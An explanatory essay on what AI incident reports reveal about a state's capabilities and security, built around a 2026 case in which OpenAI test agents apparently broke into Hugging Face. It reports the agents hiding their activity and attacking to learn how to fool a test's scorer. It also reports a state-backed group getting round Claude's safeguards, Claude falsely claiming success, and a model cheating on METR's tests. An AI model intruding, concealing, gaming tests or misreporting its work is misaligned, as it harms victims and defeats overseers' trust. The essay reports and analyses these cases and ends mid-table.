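# What AI incident reports reveal about a state's capabilities and security posture

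## What an AI incident report contains and who reads it

An AI incident is an event in which the malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does. An incident report is any written account of one. Companies publish some reports and send others to regulators. Since September 2026 the United States and China have been working on a way to exchange reports, so that neither government mistakes the other's accident for an attack. A notification is a report that one government sends to another. The sender is the government that issues it, and the rival is the competing government that receives and studies it.

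A warning is useful only if it contains true facts about what went wrong, and many of those facts also describe the sender. Leakage is what a rival learns about the sender from a report beyond its baseline knowledge, which is what it already knew from public sources, its own use of the models, victims' records and espionage.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, later found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to conceal their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by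 Voice of America.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released their own findings (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

A foreign intelligence analyst can read all four without having to steal anything. Together they provide a rough count of the agents OpenAI had running in one test, evidence that those agents could get into a working company's systems, and the fact that the victim went public before OpenAI had identified the source. If Washington had instead sent Beijing a private notification in July, it would have had to decide whether to include each of these facts to make the warning credible or leave it out to keep Beijing uncertain.

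### Why a company's report is evidence about a state

OpenAI is a private company responsible for its own mistakes, but a rival that learns what an OpenAI agent can do also learns something about what the US government could do, or could soon do. The most capable models in the United States and China come from companies, and a government that wanted to use such models for espionage, cyber operations or weapons research would probably start with what its companies have built.

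The two governments already treat the technology this way. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in the week of the November summit it extended the rules to remote access to certain chips and servers, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. When the contest is that close, even modest evidence about the size of the gap is useful.

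One company's incident report is better evidence of a country's capabilities than of its security. If the company's model can do something, the country has a model that can do it. But the company's monitoring may be much worse than that of other laboratories, which may already have fixed the same weakness, and a public post-mortem contains nothing direct about classified systems. A rival that judges a whole country's defences by one company's incident will therefore often be wrong.

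The evidence is also lopsided, because most of the incidents that worry the public have come from US laboratories, as AFP noted in *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Some insiders say instead that Chinese models are not yet sophisticated enough to go rogue in alarming ways. An American analyst can therefore infer little from the lack of Chinese reports, which could reflect a weaker industry or a more secretive one.

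Even a short, defensive statement can reveal something about a developer's capabilities and security. In October 2026 a team of investigators with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents, with links to the Chinese company Tencent, that had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, and that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models. Readers can learn from this reply that Tencent tests other developers' models as agents and that these agents had access to the open web. They can also see that outsiders reported the activity before Tencent explained it, but not whether Tencent's own monitors had already noticed it.

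Across all such documents a rival looks for five things:

- how capable the sender's models are, that is, what they can do with little or no human help;
- the scale of use, or how much the models run, which one can count in agents, sessions or agent-hours;
- monitoring coverage, the share of relevant events that the sender's monitoring detects;
- security weaknesses, meaning the places where a safeguard was missing or failed;
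- speed of response, which includes the detection lag (the time from the start of an incident to the sender's first awareness of it) and the time the sender then takes to contain the problem.

Monitoring, weaknesses and speed together make up the sender's security posture.

### Post-mortems, regulatory reports and notifications

How much a rival can learn depends heavily on who wrote the report and for whom.

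A public post-mortem, which anyone can read, usually comes from the company whose system failed, from the victim, or from investigators one of them has let in. The company decides what goes into its own report, subject to its lawyers and its concern for its reputation, so its omissions may be deliberate. It doesn't control the other accounts. Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. Beijing can read such an announcement from a third country whether or not OpenAI or Washington wants it to.

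A regulatory report goes from a company to a public authority, usually because a law or a code requires it. In the European Union it goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and in California to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public doesn't normally see these reports. The EU's AI Act requires the authorities to keep them confidential, and California exempts them from its public records law, although the state may pass them to the federal government and will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries from 2027. A rival would have to wait for such a summary or obtain the original by espionage. American companies that operate in Europe also report to a foreign authority, so the US government may not be the only one with details of an American incident.

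Notifications go from one government to another and tend to be early and incomplete. Confidentiality rules can keep them from the press and the public, but not from the rival government that receives them. That government can give the text to its technical experts and intelligence services, who will compare it with any post-mortems and victims' logs they can find.

The three kinds of report depend on one another. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Much of what a government knows about an incident inside a laboratory will come from the laboratory, so the forms that companies fill in for regulators are the best available guide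 to what a notification could contain.

### The fields in a report

The most detailed of these forms is European. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter lists the minimum contents of a serious incident report, and the Commission has issued a template.

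California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), requires far less. The state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. In *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed 29 criteria that any country may adopt, to make reports comparable across borders.

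The table sets the main fields against the inference that each one feeds.

| Field | Which scheme includes it | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | EU Code, with best approximations where exact dates are unclear; SB 53 and the OECD framework have a date field | How long the incident ran, and so how quickly the sender contained it |
| Date of detection | Implicit in the EU Code and SB 53, whose reporting deadlines run from awareness or discovery | Detection lag, and indirectly monitoring coverage |
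| Model or system involved | EU Code; OECD framework | Which model has the capability on display |
| Internal use | SB 53 | Whether the sender's companies run models that they have not released |
| Chain of events | EU Code; short description in SB 53 and the OECD framework | Model capability, and the points at which a safeguard could have stopped the incident but did not |
| Root cause, including failed or circumvented safeguards | EU Code | Security weaknesses, some of which other companies may share |
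| Harm and who suffered it | EU Code; OECD framework | What the model can do to a real target |
| Response or remedy | EU Code | Speed of response, and what was missing before the fix |
| Related patterns and near misses | EU Code | Monitoring coverage and, if the report gives totals, scale of use |

The fields differ in how much they expose about the sender. A description of the harm is mostly about the victim, who may well have published it already, while the chain of events and the root cause are mostly about the sender. Regulators need those last two most to prevent a repeat, so the European form covers them at length. A foreign government with an intrusion under way on its own networks more urgently needs to know which systems are at risk, whether the activity is deliberate, and how to stop it. A notification to that government can therefore contain much less than a European regulatory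 report.

None of the three schemes has a specific field for scale of use, such as the number of agents in operation, which a rival would like to know. Counts still get into reports in other ways. METR's figures for the Hugging Face agents appeared because the investigators were explaining how the agents collaborated, which is hard to do without saying how many there were.

Under California's SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not have qualified, so a government relying on that law might never have received a report to pass on.

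### Where notification between the United States and China stands

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of an alert system days before Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The two countries would use it to flag incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). On 25 September the White House announced an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (CNA, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed the channel the next day, along with a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with its next round in November (*Urgent*, 2026).

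The two governments described the deal in nearly the same terms, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept "artificial intelligence". The ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The lack of a definition of "incident" is a bigger problem. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom AFP interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

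Outside experts have suggested which incidents might trigger a notification. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks that anything touching nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. The choice of trigger affects how much information leaks. Under Triolo's, a government would have to report many small breaches, each with a little information about its companies' agents, while Chan's would produce a handful of notifications about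 disasters that the world would probably hear of anyway.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line for warning each other when something serious goes wrong. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his remarks.

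A week later, several people familiar with the discussions said the notification mechanism that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed in September was still not operational, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. They did not explain the delay but said the two governments had relied until then largely on direct contacts between senior officials. VOA (2026) attributes the same account to Reuters, so the two articles are one report based on unnamed sources.

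Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account that Global Times carried, Xi called for stronger communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of the channel. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

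News coverage up to early December gives no sign that the channel is running. The steps taken on the American side have been domestic. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. They also promised a process for checking that models do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The milestones CNA lists do not include a duty to report incidents to the government, which Triolo thinks both countries need before they can notify each other.

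## How a rival turns a report into an estimate

How much a report reveals depends on what the rival already knows. A well-informed rival may learn nothing new from pages of technical detail but still use one careless clause to settle a question its analysts have argued over for months.

### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, since the claim is four times likelier to be false than true. The rule is then a single multiplication:

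odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the sender would have issued this report if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would have done so if the claim were false.

The figures in this example are invented. A rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender has an unreleased model stronger than any it sells. The rival then receives a notification about an intrusion by AI agents. Its analysts think that a sender with such a model would issue a report like this 60% of the time, and a sender without one 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 6:4 and the rival's estimate to 60%.

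The same report has a different effect on rivals who start elsewhere (the figures are again invented, and the ratio is 6 throughout):

| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 6 to 49 | 11% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 54 to 1 | 98% |

A rival that was already nearly sure gains 8 percentage points of confidence, and one that was in real doubt gains 40. The sending state therefore can't tell from the text alone how much a report reveals. It also has to guess what the rival believed beforehand, whether it measures the change in percentage points or in bits, the unit information theorists prefer.

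The ratio of 6 is itself a judgement, because nobody has a record of how governments with and without secret models write their notifications. If the analysts can say only that the ratio is between 3 and 12, the 20% rises to somewhere between 43% and 75%.

Now suppose that the victim of the intrusion is a company in the rival's own country, and that the rival learned everything in the notification from the company's server logs a week earlier. The analysts moved from 20% to 60% when they read the logs. Given what they already know, the notification is equally likely whether or not the sender has the stronger model. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so it leaks nothing on this point and their estimate stays at 60%. An analyst who forgets about the logs and multiplies by 6 again counts the same evidence twice and reaches odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

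Victims often know a good deal about an attack before the AI developer reports it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had already worked out the timeline and which credentials the attackers had touched, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. A government that had obtained those logs would have learned little more about the intrusion itself from OpenAI's later description, but it would have learned the attacker's identity.

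### Wording and omissions

OpenAI (2026) first took responsibility on 21 July, blaming a combination of its models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on sale that month. The company could have written "two of our models", but by comparing them it told every reader that it had an unreleased model stronger than the one on sale.

Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out that the word "including" left room for other models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told the magazine that the company mentioned two models but called it a combination of different ones. Writers use "including" out of habit, so the word alone deserves a likelihood ratio barely above 1. Brockman's unwillingness to say the list was complete deserves a slightly higher one.

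Analysts could check their estimates against the reports of 26 August. OpenAI's technical report names only two models in the Hugging Face intrusion. It describes a third, also internal, in separate activity against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The report would not have confirmed an analyst's guess that a third model took part in the intrusion, but the analyst would have been right to suspect that another model was active that month.

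By the same rule, a missing fact is evidence only if the sender would normally have included it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, and that the company did not respond when asked about it. OpenAI may have thought the prompt unimportant, though a suspicious reader might conclude that it was embarrassing. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research published some of the missing information the same day. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, each agent was told to use only the intended method and warned that any other would fail. These instructions reflect better on OpenAI than its silence did, so it is less likely that the company left the prompt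 out to conceal it.

The investigators' own report has a different kind of gap. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, and a bracketed note marks where it cited intellectual property as grounds for removing some context about how the internal model was trained and used. Without the note, readers would not know that anything was missing. With it, they know the topic and can infer that OpenAI may consider this model's training worth protecting. The hint is weak because almost any company would protect its training methods.

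### Three accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

A rival usually learns more from comparing reports than from studying one closely, because different writers see different parts of an event. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood analysis followed a month later.

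| Account | What its writers could see | What readers got mainly from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's timeline, in Schneier | Its own platform logs, and agents' logs recovered from an outside server | About 17,600 actions, timed to the minute; the customer content reached (five datasets) |
| OpenAI's technical report | Internal alerts, records and staff | Related events since May; when the company noticed; the order in which it shut things down |
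| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 agent transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and the messages they exchanged | The number of agents and messages; the split between models; why the agents did it |

The accounts disagree about motive. Hugging Face believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test by stealing its solutions, and OpenAI's statement of 21 July gave much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A foreign government with only Hugging Face's logs would have had an accurate record of the actions but would probably have misunderstood their purpose. A government trying to work out whether another state ordered the attack most needs to know that purpose.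 Here both explanations suggest that no state ordered it, but in another case such a mistake could matter a great deal.

A rival can also compare reports to work out facts that none of them states. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, and the METR and Redwood team counted about 700 agents in the attack, which gives roughly 25 recorded actions per agent. The true number is probably higher, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, so a rival could use 25 as a minimum.

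Some apparent conflicts between reports come from differences in time zones and definitions, which an analyst could mistake for concealment. Hugging Face's record begins on 9 July at 02:28 UTC, while OpenAI dates the first exploitation to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. At 02:28 UTC it was still the evening of 8 July in California, and the 11–13 July dates refer to a later stage of the attack.

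The strongest match came from the two companies' private records. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after an intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account that OpenAI had identified. Two unrelated incidents would be very unlikely to share all three, so the likelihood ratio strongly favored a single incident. An intelligence service with copies of both sets of records could also have made the match, possibly sooner.

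Agreement among the three published accounts is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, supplied the data for the METR and Redwood analysis, and commented on that analysis in draft, including its emphasis and tone. OpenAI's own report drew in part on the METR and Redwood investigators' work, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. Where all three accounts agree, a rival may be counting one source three times, the same error as with the double-counted logs.

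### Earlier reports from the same sender

OpenAI described the incident at least four times in five weeks: in the statement of 21 July, updates a week later, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the report of 26 August. It first called the model "pre-release", then on 28 July described it as an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. By late August, OpenAI was describing a model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol that it had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. For a rival trying to guess OpenAI's next release, "pre-release" was the most informative word in the first statement, but it was misleading.

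The starting point of the story also changed. The July statement described a test that went wrong. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the software developer Simon Willison compiled from the Black Hat talk, begins on 7 May, two months before the intrusion. A reader of the whole series learns how much OpenAI's account of an incident can change from first to last, and can discount its next initial account accordingly.

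A government that sends many notifications will create a record of the same sort. Suppose nine of a sender's notifications name the model involved and the tenth does not. The tenth would look unremarkable on its own, but after the other nine, the omission suggests that the sender would rather not discuss the model or does not yet know which one it was. A standard form makes such comparisons easier for the rival because it shows exactly which box is empty.

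### Silence

A rival can also learn from the absence of a report if it had reason to expect one. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious incident has happened in the sender's laboratories, and that the sender reports 80% of such incidents (both figures are invented). The chance of silence is 20% if an incident has happened and 100% if none has, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 and the rival's estimate falls from 50% to 17%. If the sender reports only 10% of its incidents, the ratio is 0.9 and the estimate falls only to 47%. Silence from a government that rarely reports anything is therefore almost no evidence, which is one reason American analysts can infer so little from the lack of Chinese reports.

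Silence is far more informative when the rival already knows that an incident took place. The rival then has to work out whether the sender has failed to notice the incident or is hiding it. Between Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and OpenAI's on 21 July, an observer who had somehow traced the agents to OpenAI could not have told which from silence alone. OpenAI says it had not noticed its agents' involvement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Anyone who saw that request would have had good evidence that OpenAI did not know, since a company hiding its responsibility would have had less reason to ask.

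### The Smyth Report and the Kyshtym accident

States read each other's disclosures this way long before AI. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Princeton University Press then published it as a book, without a sentence from the government's first printing about "poisoning", the build-up in a reactor of fission products that absorb neutrons and can slow or stop the chain reaction.

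A Soviet translation came out in 1946. The blogger voiks recounts in *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»* that the translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet the missing sentence appears word for word in the Russian text. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who studied the translation, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had read the report in great detail. He thought Moscow was very unlikely to have missed the other passages that Americans hoped it would overlook.

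The evidence shows that somebody in Moscow had both versions and used both, but it doesn't establish the lesson now drawn from the case, that a deletion draws attention to what was removed. A translator who started with the first printing and later switched to the Princeton text would have produced the same result without thinking about the deletion. It is also unclear how much the sentence taught anyone, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the bomb project and its physicists may already have known about the problem.

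Later edits can draw attention, though. In July 2026 Hugging Face revised its account of the intrusion to make clear that Modal, a cloud company whose customer the agents had used as a staging post, had not itself been breached. Hugging Face did not announce the change, but Forlini reported it the same day. A government that corrects a notification should expect the rival to compare the two versions.

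The Kyshtym accident is a test of the opposite strategy, which is to say nothing. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works, near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals, and contaminated a long strip of countryside. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. When Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in London, mentioned the disaster in New Scientist in 1976, John Hill, chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish.

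Medvedev looked for proof in scientific journals, where Soviet ecologists had published many papers on radioactive strontium and caesium in lakes, soil, plants and animals. They presented the work as experimental and generally did not say where it took place. Medvedev argued in *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (1979) that the lakes were too large and the animals too numerous for anyone to have contaminated them on purpose. The species fitted the southern Urals, and the ages of the contamination pointed to 1957 or 1958. *Analysis of the 1957–1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), by John Trabalka and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, used the same literature and also concluded that a nuclear waste accident had happened in that province. It dated the accident to the winter of 1957–58, a few months after it actually happened.

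No single paper proved much, because a large experiment could explain any one of them, but together they made a case. In a made-up example, five papers that each double the odds multiply them by 32, which raises a 5% suspicion to 63%. This holds only if the papers are independent, and several studies of one lake by one laboratory would not be.

Outsiders succeeded in reconstructing the event publicly by inference, but it took them about twenty years, and by then the result could have had little effect on anyone's military planning. CIA files released in 1977 show that the agency had held reports of an accident in the area for years, so analysts in Washington learned less from the ecological papers than other readers did.

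### Where the method fails

Even after Medvedev's book, some experts were unconvinced. Diane Soran and Danny Stillman of Los Alamos National Laboratory argued in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982) that years of careless waste handling and smaller releases could account for the contamination without one great explosion. They had much of the same evidence as the Oak Ridge group. Analysts who start out thinking a catastrophe is very unlikely need far more evidence to accept that one happened. With a prior of 1%, a report with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability to just under 6%, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

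Priors about intent may be the most dangerous ones between rival states. Schneier asked readers to imagine that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had come from a Chinese company, and thought this would have caused an international crisis. The logs would have been the same, but Americans would have been more likely to suspect a deliberate attack before reading them. A notification calling the incident an accident has to overcome that belief with very little text. Officials in Beijing would start with their own assumptions about American companies.

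The sender may also word its report to mislead the rival. In the first example, the ratio was 6 because only 10% of senders without a stronger model would write such a report. If some of them would bluff to look further ahead than they are, that figure might be 40%. The ratio would then fall to 1.5, and the rival should raise its estimate only from 20% to 27%. A sender that wants to seem weaker can do the reverse and describe a powerful research system as an ordinary product. Once a rival suspects deliberate wording, it learns much less from closely reading words like "including". Facts that a third party can check, such as a credential or the time of an alert, are more reliable evidence.

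Finally, analysts tend to find what they expect. People who test AI systems often see them cheat by looking for answers, and the first accounts of the Hugging Face attack gave that as the motive. The METR and Redwood investigators corrected this with better data. But they had so much material that they relied on AI agents to search it, and the agents often took on the point of view of the transcript they were summarising. Wijk and colleagues expect that errors remain, and think the summaries may make the attack seem better coordinated than it was. A foreign intelligence service with the same volume of text would probably use similar tools, and its officers would be looking for signs of a capable and hostile opponent. Analysts can partly guard against this by writing down, before they open the report, what they would expect it to contain if the claim were true and if it were false.

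## What a report reveals about model capability

An analyst assessing how capable the sender's models are will look in a report for a few facts: which model was involved, what it achieved, how much it did without human help, what tools, time and computing it had, and which safeguards the developer had switched off. The details about computing and safeguards show how much of the result came from the model's own ability. If an agent breaks into a company after its developer has removed the filters and given it a very large amount of computing, that is weaker evidence of capability than the same break-in by an agent on an ordinary subscription.

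### Two reports compared

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that only a few of its staff used. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, played a smaller part. OpenAI ran both models without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. It also gave the agents varying allowances of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working through a problem. Some allowances were far larger than any OpenAI's customers can get.

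*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) concludes with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on companies and government agencies. The report attributes 80% to 90% of the work to the model.

| Fact | OpenAI on the Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic on the espionage campaign |
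|---|---|---|
| Model | Mostly an unreleased research model; also GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude, through a product on sale |
| Deed | Administrator-level access to several of a working company's systems | Break-ins at a small number of about thirty targets |
| Human help | None; staff did not know about the attack | Decisions at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign |
| Time and computing | Under 13 hours from the first commands on one machine to administrator-level access; some budgets beyond those on sale | Thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second |
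| Safeguards | Cyber filters off | On, but the attackers got round them |

Anthropic's percentage depends on what the company counted, which limits what it shows about the model's capability. A model that sends thousands of requests will account for nearly all the activity in a log, even if the people who chose the targets and approved each stage supplied much of the skill. The four to six human decision points are a better guide to how independent the model was. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes falsely claimed success, for example by reporting login details that did not work, and considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

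Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The campaign involved several human decisions and the intrusion involved none, but some of that difference comes from the circumstances. OpenAI's agents had no filters and larger budgets, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company, so there was no human operator whose decisions could be counted. A rival might mistake the whole difference for ten months' progress in American models.

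A report can also reveal something about how a developer made a model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) considers this risk in its proposal for a US clearing house for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities. Companies would report the model's identity, its test results and the computing power used to train it, but leave out its architecture, training data and training techniques, which thieves could use to build a competing system.

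OpenAI's report goes a little beyond that line by disclosing the research model's rough size and training aims. Since the model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader can infer that its extra ability probably came from the training. That would interest a country short of advanced chips, although the training may have needed a lot of computing power.

### The public yardsticks

An analyst needs something public to compare the deed with before calling it evidence of a particular level of ability.

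The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR estimates how long human experts take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the time an agent takes. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

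OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Its 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

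The closest measure of hacking ability is a set of simulated network attacks run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI builds a practice network and counts how many steps of a complete attack a model can finish. One simulation, a corporate network called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Newer models have probably done better. The network has no active defenders, so finishing it doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

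Developers also publish danger thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level.

A rival can compare these descriptions with the wording of an incident report. OpenAI's August report said that its agents had found new vulnerabilities and attacked "hardened production environments" on their own. That comes close to the Critical description, though one company's systems are not "many" systems. Even people with good access can disagree about whether a threshold written in words has been met. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of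 METR thought, after reading METR's study of Anthropic, that the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

### From a deed to a level

In this hypothetical example, an analyst reads that an agent broke into a company, and estimates that the break-in would have taken a human expert 20 hours. In a simplified version of METR's curve, a model's odds of success equal its time horizon divided by the human time. (METR fits the steepness of the real curve separately for each model.) A model with a 10-hour horizon therefore has odds of 10 to 20, or a 33% chance. A model with a 2-hour horizon has odds of 2 to 20, or a 9% chance.

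If the agent succeeded on its only attempt, that success was about 3.7 times more likely with the stronger model, so the analyst should become noticeably more confident that the sender has it. But if fifty agents tried separately and the report mentions only the one that got in, the chance of at least one success is 99% with the weaker model and nearly 100% with the stronger. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the analyst has learned almost nothing about which model it was.

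Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and passed discoveries to one another. The intrusion is good evidence of what a large group of agents can do together, which METR's time horizon does not measure, and weaker evidence about any single agent. Incident reports would reveal much more about reliability if they gave the number of attempts as well as successes, but they seldom do, because a failed attempt usually causes no incident.

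The estimate of 20 hours is also uncertain. The same break-in may take a day's work at a careless company and a month's at a careful one, and the rival may know little about the victim's defences.

### Lower bounds and test conditions

Even a well-documented incident gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. A model that completes a 20-hour task may also be able to complete a 200-hour task that nobody has given it.

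Incident reports rarely reveal an upper limit on a model's capability, but OpenAI's did. The cybersecurity test OpenAI's agents were taking has 898 tasks, and no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them in OpenAI's own runs. A rival can conclude that OpenAI's models, including the unreleased ones it had tested, had a limit on this kind of work. The limit may be in the test, though, since its developers suspected that some tasks were impossible.

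The conditions of the run matter as much as the choice of model. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. Those conditions changed what the model tended to do, but its underlying skill may have been the same. An incident requires both the skill and the tendency to use it, so a rival that reads about an incident cannot easily tell whether the model was unusually capable or was an ordinary one running with unusually few restraints.

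METR ran into the problem of test conditions when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol before the intrusion. METR (2026) had the final model, a second version that it describes as "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In this context, cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

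| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
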